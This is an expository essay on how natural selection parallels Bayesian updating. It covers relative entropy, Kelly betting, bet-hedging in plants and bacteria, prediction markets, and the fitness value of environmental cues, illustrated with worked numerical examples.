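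One quantity does change in a fixed direction in many such cases. Ethan Akin proved a version of this result in 1979, and Harper restates it in terms of inference. It concerns an evolutionarily stable state, a mixture of types such that, in any slightly different population, individuals in the proportions of the mixture would do better on average than the population does. Call the mixture m and the current frequencies q. In continuous time the logarithm of q_i changes at a rate equal to the fitness of type i minus mean fitness. Since D(m||q) contains q only in the term −(sum of m_i log q_i), it changes at the rate

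−[(average fitness under the frequencies m) − (mean fitness)]

which is negative exactly when m is evolutionarily stable. So the relative entropy of the stable mixture from the current population keeps falling until the population reaches the mixture. Harper calls it potential information. The theorem requires that all the types be present in the mixture, and it applies only to populations that start close enough to it.

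Harper also states the result for separate generations, provided fitness is always positive, but that version is not true in general. The proof uses the fact that an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average, and applies it in the wrong direction. Whether the result holds depends on how strongly fitness reacts to frequency. If each of two types has a fitness of 2 minus its own frequency, the stable mixture is half and half. A population that starts at 20 and 80 per cent moves to 27 and 73, and the relative entropy falls from 0.32 bits to 0.17. If instead a type's fitness halves with every ten-point rise in its percentage frequency, the even mixture is still evolutionarily stable, because the rarer type is always fitter. But in a population that starts at 40 and 60 per cent, the rarer type is four times as fit and jumps to 73 per cent, and the relative entropy rises from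 0.03 bits to 0.17. In the next generation the same type drops to 10 per cent, so the population overshoots the stable mixture both times, and by more the second time. A Bayesian observer can't overshoot in this way, because the evidence doesn't change in response to the observer's beliefs.

### Mutation, chance and missing types

Mutation fits the Bayesian scheme better than its critics suggest, but it changes the problem that the scheme solves. Akyıldız splits each generation into a Bayesian update, which is selection, and a step that moves probability between types, which is mutation. A hidden Markov model has the same two steps because the true state can change between observations. Suppose that, between draws, the person with the urns replaces urn 1 with urn 2 one time in ten. After a red ball the observer gives the urns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and after allowing for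 a swap, 0.45, 0.30, 0.125 and 0.125. These are the frequencies that the four types had earlier, when a tenth of type 1's offspring mutated into type 2. In nature, however, the environment may be constant, and a population that mutates in it then corresponds to an observer who wrongly believes that the true state can change.

Iacovacci's *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* draws a different conclusion from mutation. It treats each mutant offspring as a small experiment, with the parent as the control and the difference in fitness as the effect of the mutation. For fixed fitnesses, the change in mean fitness is then the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness, plus the average change in fitness that mutation causes in offspring, weighted by the parents' fitness. In the four-type example the variance is 1.5, so selection raises mean fitness by 0.75. If a tenth of type 1's offspring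 become type 2, mutation lowers it by 0.1, and mean fitness goes from 2 to 2.65. The formula separates the effects of selection and mutation, which the Bayesian reading merges, but the exact formula, like that reading, assumes an infinite population.

In a finite population, chance also changes the frequencies. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayes and Darwin*, match this case with the particle filter, a method for approximating Bayesian inference with a limited number of samples. At each step, the computer draws new samples from the old ones, giving more weight to those with a higher likelihood. Geneticists use the same procedure, called the Wright–Fisher model, to describe a population of constant size in which each offspring has a randomly chosen parent. The approximation improves with more samples. With eight individuals, two of each type, type 3 is expected to make up an eighth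 of the next generation, but there is a 34 per cent chance that it leaves no offspring. With 400 individuals, that chance is negligible.

Selection alone cannot bring back a lost type, just as no data can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero. Neither update can introduce a new candidate, so Shalizi's theorems guarantee only the best of the hypotheses that the prior allows. Mutation does introduce new types, but Bayes' rule has no counterpart to it unless the statistician puts every possible variant into the prior beforehand.

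### A match of labels?

Frank concluded in 2012 that the correspondence, as it stood, provided "little more than a match of labels". He thought that calling frequencies a prior and relative fitness new information added nothing to what the equation already shows about selection, although someone might yet develop the analogy usefully.

Campbell replied that Bayesian inference is, by definition, any process that performs a Bayesian update, so selection is inference and Frank's own paper is a theory of it. This would let evolutionary theory borrow results from statistics, machine learning and control theory. But the definition is too broad, because almost any growing quantities fit the replicator equation, and changes in car makers' market shares would then count as inference too. Shalizi claims only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. The converse holds only if the types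 are hypotheses about something.

Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025) concede that the correspondence between selection and Bayes' rule has "remained largely a mathematical curiosity". In *Redefining Fitness*, they propose defining a type's fitness in an environmental state as the probability that the type, treated as a model of the environment, assigns to that state, times a factor that is the same for all types. Fitness is then a property a type has before selection rather than a record of how many offspring it left, which removes the complaint that "the fittest survive" is circular.

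The paper's further claim, that selection makes a population mirror its environment and so maximises the mutual information between the two, doesn't follow. In its example, each of two types suits one of two environmental states, with a fitness of 2 in the matching state and 1/2 in the other. Suppose the first state occurs 70 per cent of the time. The paper predicts that the types will settle at 70 and 30 per cent. But the first type's log fitness averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 bits per generation and the second's averages −0.4, so the odds in favour of the first grow by 0.8 bits per generation. After 20 generations they are typically about 65,000 to 1. Shalizi's theorems predict this concentration, and a population with only one type left has no mutual information with its environment. The paper gets its answer by letting selection run to completion in each state separately and then averaging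 the results. That describes many populations that each live in an unchanging place, like cacti in the desert, rather than one population in a changing environment.

Czégel and colleagues suggest that the frequencies of types in a population optimally encode the regularities of a changing environment and so predict future environments. Under the hidden Markov model, this would require a large population in which mutation converts one type into another at the same rate as the environment changes from one state to another.

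So far statistics has gained more from the correspondence than biology has. Shalizi reports finding the convergence theorems through the analogy with evolution. Pathiraja and Wacker, in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, study the link partly to find better algorithms for difficult inference problems. Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025), in *From Bayes to Darwin*, use the particle filter to model how Darwinian evolution could emerge from a system that selection had shaped for inference. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) describes a game model in which the replicator equation performs the Bayesian update, which motivates a fitness logarithmic in probabilities. In biological terms, Shalizi's main theorem implies that the type with the highest mean log fitness wins in a fluctuating environment,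 which biologists already knew as a result about geometric mean fitness.

Frank's verdict therefore still holds for biology, though he underrates what the analogy has done for statistics. Bettencourt and colleagues propose directly measuring how types relate to states of the environment. If such measurements, made before selection, predicted the winning type better than growth rates alone do, they would answer Frank's open challenge.

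## Log fitness and Kelly betting

Shalizi's theorem ranks types in a fluctuating environment by mean log fitness, which can reverse their ranking by mean fitness. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common. A risky type of plant leaves 4 offspring in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, while a steady type leaves 1.2 every year. The risky type has the higher mean fitness, 2.1 against 1.2. But over ten wet years and ten dry ones, in any order, its population is multiplied by 4^10 × 0.2^10 ≈ 0.11, while the steady type's is multiplied by 1.2^20 ≈ 38. The risky type's mean log fitness is (2 − 2.32)/2 = −0.16 doublings a year, and the steady type's is 0.26.

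A lineage's size is a product of yearly growth factors, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per year. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches mean log fitness over many years. The average size over all possible weather is far above the typical size. On average the risky type grows 2.8 million-fold in 20 years, but three quarters of that average comes from runs with at least 19 wet years, which have a one in 50,000 chance of occurring. Kelly used the logarithm in gambling for the same reason, that it adds up over repeated bets, which doesn't depend on how the gambler values money. Kelly contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His winnings add up instead of multiplying, so he should maximise the expected return on each bet.

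The logarithm matters only for risks that a whole lineage shares. If every plant had its own patch of ground with its own weather, about half of a large risky lineage would leave 4 offspring each year and the other half 0.2, so the lineage would grow 2.1-fold every year and soon outnumber the steady type. Donaldson-Matasci's *The fitness value of information in an uncertain environment* gives the general rule that selection favours high mean fitness when individuals face independent risks, and high mean log fitness when everyone faces the same risk at once. If both kinds of risk occur, one averages fitness over the individuals within each year, takes the logarithm, and averages the logarithms over the years.

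The difference between shared and individual risks may have shaped how animals respond to risk. According to Robson and Samuelson's *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (2019), evolution may select for greater aversion to shared risks than to individual ones. In *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019) simulated evolution and found that a preference for variable payoffs evolved where individuals' conditions were less correlated. In *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (2023) prove that maximising growth under individual risks is equivalent to ordinary utility maximisation, while under shared risks it is equivalent to choosing the portfolio that grows fastest, which is the problem Kelly solved.

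### Kelly's horse race

A gambler bets on one race after another. Horse i wins with probability p_i, and the track pays o_i dollars for every dollar on the winner. The gambler divides all available wealth among the horses, with a share b_i on horse i, and does the same with the proceeds in the next race. If horse i wins, wealth changes by a factor of b_i o_i. The growth rate, in doublings per race, is therefore

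G = sum of p_i log2(b_i o_i)

The odds also imply probabilities. Let r_i = 1/o_i, the chance of winning at which a bet on horse i would break even on average. If the track keeps no money for itself, the r_i add up to 1. Replacing o_i with 1/r_i, and multiplying and dividing by p_i inside the logarithm, gives

G = sum of p_i log2(p_i/r_i) − sum of p_i log2(p_i/b_i) = D(p||r) − D(p||b)

The gambler can't change D(p||r), which depends on how far the odds are from the true probabilities. D(p||b) is zero only when b equals p. In Kelly's paper, the best policy is therefore to bet in proportion to the probabilities and ignore the odds.

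Suppose a favourite wins 80 per cent of its races against a single outsider, and the track pays two dollars for each dollar bet on either horse. The implied probabilities r are 1/2 each, and D(p||r) is 0.278 bits.

| Share on favourite | Share on outsider | Growth lost (bits per race) | Growth rate (bits per race) | Average factor per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.278 | 0 | 1.00 |
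| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 1.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.278 | 1.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.202 | 0.076 | 1.54 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.618 | −0.340 | 1.59 |
| 1.00 | 0 | infinite | minus infinity | 1.60 |

Proportional betting doubles the gambler's money about every 3.6 races. Staking 99 per cent of wealth on the favourite has a higher expected return on every race, but it loses money in the long run because each win by the outsider wipes out 98 per cent of the gambler's wealth. Staking everything on the favourite has the highest expected return, but after 50 races the gambler has only one chance in 70,000 of having any money left. The proportional bettor's stake on the outsider returns only 40 cents on the dollar on average, but its payout is all the bettor has left when the favourite loses. Kelly observed that a classical gambler never makes bets with a negative expected gain.

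If the track does take a cut, a gambler can no longer hold money back by placing bets that cancel out, so the formula with two relative entropies no longer holds. Kelly worked out this case too. If the track returns only 1.80 dollars for each dollar bet on the winner, the gambler should keep 45 per cent of wealth unbet, put 55 per cent on the favourite and bet nothing on the outsider. Growth falls to 0.19 bits per race.

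If the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler's wealth grows only if D(p||b) is smaller than D(p||r), meaning the bets are closer than the odds to the true probabilities. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that bet repeatedly over long periods, uses this condition to explain where profit comes from. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) extends the result from horse races to continuous trading in financial markets. A portfolio's growth falls short of the best possible growth by the relative entropy between the actual probabilities and those for which the portfolio would have been the best choice.

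### Organisms that hedge their bets

A lineage can divide its offspring among different forms, or phenotypes, much as the gambler divides wealth among horses. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Donaldson-Matasci gives the example of desert Indianwheat, an annual plant. Only a fraction of its seeds germinate each year, so a drought cannot kill them all.

Lachmann, Donaldson-Matasci and Bergstrom (2009), in *The fitness value of information*, begin with the extreme case in which an organism survives only if its phenotype matches the year. In their example, the matching phenotype leaves 7 offspring in one kind of year and 3.5 in the other. Let p_e be the frequency of environment e, d_e the fitness of the phenotype that matches it, and x_e the share of offspring with that phenotype. The lineage grows by a factor of x_e d_e in such a year, as the gambler's wealth grows by b_i o_i, and its growth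 rate is

sum of p_e log2(d_e) − H(p) − D(p||x)

The sum is the growth rate the lineage would have if every individual matched every year. The entropy H(p) is the growth lost by not knowing what the year will bring, and D(p||x) is the growth lost by using the wrong mix. If the 7-offspring years make up 80 per cent of the total, a lineage that splits its offspring 0.8 to 0.2 grows by 2.607 − 0.722 = 1.885 doublings a year. A lineage that splits them 0.6 to 0.4 grows by 1.753. The loss of 0.132 bits a year equals the loss per race of the gambler with the same stakes. The payoffs of 7 and 3.5 do not affect which mix is best.

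In this case, the genotypes compete like hypotheses about the weather, because x_e acts as the likelihood and d_e is the same for all genotypes. For example, the 0.6 to 0.4 genotype corresponds to the hypothesis that 60 per cent of years are of the first kind.

Dormant seeds are less extreme because they survive both wet and dry years. Suppose half of all years are wet, a seed that germinates leaves 4 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and a dormant seed survives either way. If a share g of the seeds germinates, the lineage changes by a factor of 1 + 3g in wet years and 1 − g in dry ones. Mean log fitness is highest when a third of the seeds germinate, at 0.21 doublings a year. The dormant seeds correspond to cash in hand, since a gambler betting on a horse that wins half its races and pays four for one should also stake a third of their wealth and keep the rest.

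Lachmann and colleagues treat such cases by describing each real phenotype as a mixture of imaginary ones that each survive in only one environment. A dormant seed then counts as a quarter of a bet on a wet year and three quarters of a bet on a dry one. If a third of the seeds germinate, the lineage's effective bet on a wet year is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2, which matches the true frequency of wet years. Any other mix loses growth equal to the relative entropy of the environment's frequencies with respect to the lineage's effective bets. If only one year in five is wet, the lineage cannot match that frequency, and the closest it can come is an effective bet of a quarter on wet years, with all its seeds dormant.

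Bet-hedging is harder to confirm in nature than to model, because variety within a population can also come from genetic differences or from specialised roles in a constant environment. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (Tal and Tran, 2020) mentions delayed germination in desert annuals as a promising case.

### Switching bacteria

Some bacteria hedge by switching back and forth between phenotypes. In *E. coli*, a few cells enter a slow-growing state at random, survive antibiotics that kill the others, and later return to normal growth. *Schooled by Selection* (2005) summarises a model of such switching that Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler published the same year. In the model, the environment stays in one state for a while and then changes to another, and a different phenotype grows fastest in each. Cells that switch too often spend time in a slower-growing phenotype, but if they switch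 too rarely, hardly any are ready when the environment changes.

The best rate of switching out of a phenotype is one divided by the average duration of the environment that suits it. If periods without antibiotics last 1,000 hours on average, a normal cell should have about a one in 1,000 chance per hour of entering the slow state. With more than two environments, cells should also divide their switches among the other phenotypes in proportion to how often each environment comes next. The growth lost when switching doesn't match these statistics is again a relative entropy. Bacteria that switch at twice the best rate lose an average of 0.44 bits of growth each time the environment changes, and bacteria that switch at half the best rate lose 0.28 bits.

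Kussell and Leibler also compared random switching with sensing the environment directly. Sensors use the cell's resources all the time but help only when conditions change, so random switching can do better when changes are rare. The calculation assumes a large population and that each environment lasts long enough for the mix of phenotypes to settle.

### Wealth shares as a posterior

Kelly's gambler takes the odds as given, but in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012), gamblers bet against one another and their bets determine the odds. They trade shares that pay one dollar if some event happens. Each bettor has a fixed belief about the event's probability and stakes the amount that maximises expected log wealth. The price at which purchases match sales is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

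Suppose four bettors each own a quarter of the money and give the event probabilities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The price is 0.4. The bettor who believes 0.8 spends two thirds of their wealth on shares, the one who believes 0.4 has no advantage and does not bet, and the other two each stake half of their wealth against the event. If the event happens, their shares of the money become 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as the probabilities of the four urns after a red ball under Bayes' rule. In general, a bettor's share of the wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave the outcome divided by its price, which is the likelihood divided by the marginal likelihood.

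Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with equal starting wealth and random, fixed beliefs between 0 and 1 about the probability of an event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, wealth was concentrated around a belief of 2/3, and its distribution matched the posterior for 10 successes in 15 trials almost perfectly. Money had moved towards the more accurate bettors, as frequencies move towards fitter types under natural selection.

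The wealth shares also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on any true probability. A forecaster's score is the sum of log2(1/p) over the events, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. If the market scores L and bettor i scores L_i, bettor i's share of the wealth is multiplied by 2^(L − L_i). No share can exceed 1, so L is at most L_i + log2(1/w_i), where w_i is the bettor's starting share. With four bettors who start with equal shares, the market's score is never more than 2 bits worse than the best bettor's, over any number of events, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes.

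The match with Bayes' rule depends on how people bet. Many gamblers use fractional Kelly betting, staking a fixed fraction of the full Kelly amount. This is the same as full Kelly betting on a compromise between one's own belief and the market price. In a simulation where bettors staked a fifth of the full amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread than the posterior, and recent events affected the price too much.

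### Objections to maximising log growth

The economist Paul Samuelson (not Robson's co-author) persistently criticised Kelly betting. Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 essay, concedes that someone who maximises mean log wealth will almost certainly end up richer, after enough bets, than someone with another taste for risk, but denies that this is a reason to change one's tastes. A cautious person who values wealth w at −1/w should split the stakes in the two-horse race 2/3 to 1/3, however many races are left, and accept growth of 0.215 bits instead of 0.278. A person who cares only about expected wealth should stake everything on the favourite every time.

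*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) partly reconciles the two sides. For investors whose attitude to proportional risks is the same at every level of wealth, the best portfolio over a long horizon is the Kelly portfolio for a distorted set of probabilities. For example, the cautious person's split of 2/3 to 1/3 is what proportional betting would give if the favourite won two thirds of its races instead of four fifths. Only logarithmic utility involves no distortion. Other investors respond mainly to rare sequences of events, like the 19 wet years that dominate the risky plant's average.

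Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct but holds that they do not reduce the method's practical value. An investor may reasonably prefer less growth for more safety. This objection matters less for natural selection, because nobody is choosing what to value. The outcome of interest is which type becomes common, and Samuelson's concession supports Kelly betting on that point, at least over a long enough time.

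Kelly betting can take a very long time to pull ahead. In the two-horse race, the proportional bettor has only a 68 per cent chance of being ahead of the 0.6 to 0.4 bettor after ten races, though the chance is 99 per cent after 100. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports that the log strategy can need many more plays to show its advantage when risks are high. Ziemba describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, in which each bet had an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake. Kelly betting turned 1,000 dollars into a median of 17,269, but 13 per cent of the runs ended with no profit and the worst ended with 18 dollars. Half Kelly betting had a median of 8,043 and a worst result of 145. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes a trade-off between growth and the probability of success when the number of races is finite. The trade-off approaches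 Kelly's result as the number of races increases.

Tal and Tran ask which strategy wins when lineages compete over a limited number of generations. For a given rival and number of generations, the best reply may differ from the log-optimal strategy. For example, if the favourite in a two-horse race wins 80 per cent of the time, a gambler who stakes 0.81 of her money on it and 0.19 on the other horse has an 80 per cent chance of being slightly ahead of a proportional bettor after one race. Tal and Tran follow earlier work on investment by making the starting sizes random, with the same mean for both sides, so that small margins rarely decide the contest. If both gamblers' starting money is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2 dollars, the rival's chance of finishing ahead drops to just under 50 per cent. Tal and Tran prove that, with random starting sizes, log-optimal play is the only strategy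 that is its own best reply, for any number of generations. The same holds if the winner is the first lineage to reach a given size.

Extinction is a more serious problem for the theory. Tal and Tran also simulated lineages that die out when they fall below a threshold. With a low threshold the log-optimal strategy remained the equilibrium, but with higher thresholds the equilibrium moved, disappeared or split into several. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* likewise concludes that minimising the chance of extinction is not the same as maximising geometric mean fitness or minimising the variance in fitness.

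Small departures from the log-optimal strategy can make a lineage much safer while barely slowing its growth, because relative entropy is nearly flat around its minimum. Staking 0.75 to 0.25 instead of 0.8 to 0.2 lowers the growth rate by only 4 per cent, from 0.278 to 0.268 bits, but reduces the standard deviation of log growth per race by 21 per cent. *KellyBench* reports that Bill Benter, who bet on horses on a large scale, also used fractional Kelly stakes to limit the damage from errors in his estimated probabilities. Overestimating a favourite's chance reduces growth more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true chance is 0.8, a gambler who thinks it is 0.9 loses 0.064 bits per race, while one who thinks it is 0.7 loses 0.037. *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026) finds similar strategies in biological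 models, with noticeably smaller fluctuations and almost the same average growth, but leaves open which of them natural selection favours in a finite population.

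## What a cue about the environment is worth in growth

A lineage that hedges its bets loses growth because some of its members are always prepared for the wrong conditions. A cue that predicts the conditions, even unreliably, would let the lineage change the proportion of members prepared for each condition from year to year. The fitness value of information is the best long-run growth rate with the cue minus the best growth rate without it. Lachmann and colleagues also describe it as the largest loss of fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for the ability to detect the cue and respond to it.

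Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, and every plant in a lineage receives the same cue, which is right in 80 per cent of years. The uncertainty about the weather is 1 bit without the cue and 0.722 bits with it, so the mutual information is 0.278 bits. Suppose a plant leaves 2 offspring if its phenotype suits the year and none otherwise. Without the cue, the best lineage prepares half its members for each kind of year and just replaces itself, so its growth rate is 0. With the cue, the lineage is in the same position as the gambler in the two-horse race, whose favourite won 80 per cent of the time, so it should prepare 80 per cent of its members for the predicted weather. It then multiplies by 1.6 when the cue is right and by 0.4 when it is wrong, and grows at the gambler's rate of 0.278 doublings a year.

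The value of the cue therefore equals the mutual information. Lachmann and colleagues explain this equality with an example of ten equally likely environments, in each of which only one phenotype survives. Without a cue, a tenth of the lineage survives each year. A cue that narrows the ten possibilities to five carries one bit and doubles the surviving share to a fifth.

### Why the value cannot exceed the mutual information

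Biologists had long avoided using mutual information to measure a cue's value because it ignores relevance. Lachmann and colleagues point out that the time of sunrise on Mars carries as many bits as the time of sunrise on Earth, though hardly any organism on Earth could use the Martian time. Mutual information nevertheless sets an upper limit on the value of any cue that all individuals share.

Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Shannon Information and Biological Fitness*, prove a version of this for cues that are always right. They compare lineage A, which receives the cue and responds in the best way, with lineage B, which does not receive it. B divides its members in advance into one group for each possible cue. The group for cue c behaves as A would after receiving c, and its share of B is P(c), the frequency of that cue. Each year one group behaves exactly as A does, so B's growth factor is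 at least P(c) times A's. B therefore falls behind by at most log2(1/P(c)) doublings that year, and the average of this bound is the entropy of the cue.

The same comparison works for unreliable cues. Let w(e,c) be the growth factor, in environment e, of members that respond to cue c. B's growth factor in environment e is the average over its groups, W(e) = sum over c of P(c) w(e,c). By the update rule for selection, the group that behaves as if it had received cue c produces the share

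Q(c|e) = P(c) w(e,c) / W(e)

of B's offspring. A's growth factor divided by B's is w(e,c)/W(e), which equals Q(c|e)/P(c). The average advantage of A over B is therefore

sum over e and c of P(e,c) log2(Q(c|e)/P(c))
= sum of P(e,c) log2(P(c|e)/P(c)) − sum of P(e,c) log2(P(c|e)/Q(c|e)).

The sum containing P(c|e)/P(c) is the mutual information between cue and environment. The sum subtracted from it is an average of relative entropies, so it is never negative. A therefore cannot outgrow B by more than the mutual information. The best lineage without the cue grows at least as fast as B, so the value of the cue cannot exceed the mutual information either.

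In the example, B's two groups each make up half the lineage. In a wet year the group prepared mainly for wet weather grows by a factor of 1.6 and the other by 0.4, so they produce 0.8 and 0.2 of the offspring. The cue is also right with frequency 0.8 and wrong with frequency 0.2, so P(c|e) and Q(c|e) are equal and the cue is worth its full 0.278 bits.

### When a mismatch is not fatal

Now suppose that a mismatched plant leaves 1 offspring instead of none. Without the cue, an even split multiplies the lineage by 1.5 every year, or 0.585 doublings. With the cue, the whole lineage should adopt the phenotype for the predicted weather. The lineage then doubles in the 80 per cent of years when the cue is right and stays the same size in the others, so it grows by 0.8 doublings a year. The cue is worth 0.8 − 0.585 = 0.215 doublings a year, although it still carries 0.278 bits.

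In the proof, B's groups now grow by factors of 2 and 1 and produce 2/3 and 1/3 of the offspring. The relative entropy of the distribution (0.8, 0.2) relative to (2/3, 1/3) is 0.063 bits, which accounts for the shortfall.

A cue's value in growth equals its mutual information with the environment if the lineage can match its effective bets to the true probabilities, both without the cue and after every possible cue. The imaginary phenotypes that Lachmann and colleagues used for dormant seeds show when this is possible. A plant with fitnesses of 2 in one kind of year and 1 in the other counts as a bet of two thirds on the first and one third on the second. No mixture of plants can bet more than two thirds on either kind of year, so the lineage cannot make the 80 per cent bet that the cue calls for. Here the lineage can match its bets to the probabilities only if the cue is right no more than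 two thirds of the time.

The dormant seeds come closer because their effective bets on a wet year can range from 25 to 100 per cent. If the cue is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance of rain after a dry forecast is 20 per cent, slightly below their lowest possible bet. The cue is worth 0.273 bits to them.

The gap widens when one phenotype is good enough for most years. In an example from Lachmann and colleagues, the matching phenotype leaves 5 offspring in the first environment and 3 in the second, and a mismatched one leaves 1. If the first environment occurs in one year out of ten, a lineage without a cue should prepare only for the second. A perfect cue carries 0.469 bits, but it adds growth only in the years when the first environment occurs. The gain in those years is log2(5), or 2.32 doublings, which averages to only 0.232 doublings per year.

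### Cues that differ between individuals

The bound assumes that the whole lineage gets the same cue. Suppose instead that all the plants face the same weather but each senses the moisture of its own patch of soil, and that each cue is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If every plant follows its own cue, 80 per cent of them match the weather every year. If a mismatch is fatal, the lineage multiplies by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 every year, and the cue is worth log2(1.6) = 0.678 doublings a year, more than twice the mutual information between one plant's cue and the weather.

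The errors average out among the plants within each year, before the logarithm is taken. A lineage that always followed a shared cue would die out the first time the cue was wrong, so it has to hedge. The table compares cues of different reliability. "Mild" means a mismatched plant leaves 1 offspring.

| Cue is right | Mutual information (bits) | Shared cue, fatal mismatch | Shared cue, mild mismatch | Separate cues, fatal mismatch | Separate cues, mild mismatch |
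|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.263 | 0.093 |
| 67% | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.415 | 0.152 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.215 | 0.678 | 0.263 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.315 | 0.848 | 0.341 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.415 | 1 | 0.415 |

Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, treat both cases in a single model. The environment produces a signal common to the whole population, and each individual reads it with its own errors. If a mismatch is fatal, the value is at least the mutual information between the environment and one individual's reading, and at most the mutual information between the environment and the common signal. In the soil moisture example the common signal is perfect and carries 1 bit, so the value of 0.678 is within the upper limit. That limit therefore still holds if it is based on the information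 the population receives as a whole. With mild mismatch the value can also fall below the lower limit, as it does for separate cues that are right 80 per cent of the time.

Separate cues add the most growth per bit when each one barely improves an individual's odds. If a mismatch is fatal, cues that are right 51 per cent of the time carry about 0.0003 bits each but add 0.029 doublings a year, about a hundred times as many doublings as bits. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) reports the same pattern for replicators with two phenotypes in two environments. If the overall frequencies of phenotypes and environments are fixed, more information always goes with more fitness, but the fitness gained per additional bit is infinite when there is no information and falls as information accumulates.

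Rivoire and Leibler also find that individuals that each receive their own cue can often respond well without any calculation. For example, if the rarer environment occurs in a tenth of years and individuals mismatched to the environment die, each individual should follow its cue as long as cues are wrong less than a tenth of the time. Above that error rate, some of the individuals whose cue indicates the rarer environment should ignore it.

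Errors of this kind can even be an advantage. *A Paradoxical Evolutionary Mechanism in Stochastically Switching Environments* (Cheong, Tan and colleagues, 2016) describes a model in which selection favours less accurate sensors under some conditions. To see how this can happen, suppose that the shared cue is right in 80 per cent of years, that mismatch is fatal, and that each plant obeys its own reading of the cue. If 5 per cent of plants misread it, the lineage grows by 0.076 doublings a year. If 20 per cent misread it, the lineage grows by 0.278, because the misreadings produce the same mixture as the best hedging strategy. A lineage that could hedge in some other way would gain nothing from the errors.

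### Inherited information and too few phenotypes

A cue is worth less if it repeats information the organisms already carry. Suppose each year's weather matches the previous year's with probability 0.8. If a mismatch is fatal, every survivor has the phenotype that suited last year's weather, so a lineage whose members respond to their inherited phenotype can use it as a forecast worth 0.278 bits. A shared cue that is right 80 per cent of the time then adds only 0.182 bits. In Rivoire and Leibler's general formula, the cue's value is the mutual information between the cue and this year's environment, given last year's. Engineers call the long-run version directed information. It excludes what later cues reveal about earlier conditions, because that information comes too late for organisms to act on.

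A cue can also include information that the organisms cannot act on. Rivoire and Leibler give the example of a horse race described by the full order of finish, when only bets on the winner pay. A gambler who knows the winner gains nothing by also knowing which horse will come third. They therefore group environments by their best phenotype and prove that a perfect cue is worth at most the entropy of the groups.

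In some environments, the choice of phenotype makes no difference to growth. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* models cells with two phenotypes in three environments, one rich in nutrient A, one rich in nutrient B and one poor in both. Each phenotype's population multiplies by 2.24 in the rich environment that suits it and by 0.32 in the other rich one. In the poor environment, both populations shrink to 0.08 of their size. The poor environment occurs about one eleventh of the time, so a cue that revealed only whether conditions were poor would carry 0.44 bits. This cue would add nothing to growth, because it would not favour either phenotype.

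### The least information for a given growth rate

Biologists can use rate-distortion theory to find how much information a lineage needs to reach a particular growth rate. This branch of information theory was developed to find the fewest bits needed to describe a picture or a sound within a given level of error. Biologists use lost growth in place of error.

Taylor, Tishby and Bialek (2007), in *Information and fitness*, consider a cell whose internal state g, such as the amount of an enzyme it makes, affects its growth rate f(g,s) in environment s. For any average growth rate there is a minimum mutual information between g and s. The responses that achieve it have the form

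P(g|s) = P(g) e^(λ f(g,s)) / Z(s)

where λ sets how strongly the cell responds and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the update rule again, with the overall frequency of each state as the old frequency and e^(λf) as the fitness.

Suppose the growth rate is 1 doubling for a matching phenotype and 0 for a mismatched one, as in the example with mild mismatch, and that both phenotypes are equally common overall. If e^λ is 4, the matching phenotype has a weight of 4 and the mismatched one a weight of 1, so a cell matches its environment 80 per cent of the time. Its average growth rate is then 0.8 doublings, which requires at least 0.278 bits of information. A shared cue must carry at least this much information too, even if the lineage can hedge.

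The column for a shared cue with mild mismatch can therefore be used to find how much information a given growth rate requires. Without information, the lineage grows by 0.585 doublings a year. Raising this to 0.667 takes 0.082 bits, or one bit per doubling. Going from 0.9 to 1.0 takes 0.469 bits, or nearly five bits per doubling.

Taylor and colleagues calculated the minimum information *E. coli* needs for a given growth advantage, using an earlier experimental estimate of how growth depends on the concentration of lactose and the amount of the proteins that digest it. Perfect regulation would give an average advantage of 1.6 per cent. Cells could get about 1 per cent with almost no information about lactose, by varying the amount of protein. Most of the rest required less than one bit, but the last 0.1 per cent required well over one. A cell that can only turn the gene on or off would therefore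 be at a small disadvantage, which selection could act on over thousands of generations. They estimate that if the sugar were essential for growth, the difference between one bit and two would be about 1 per cent.

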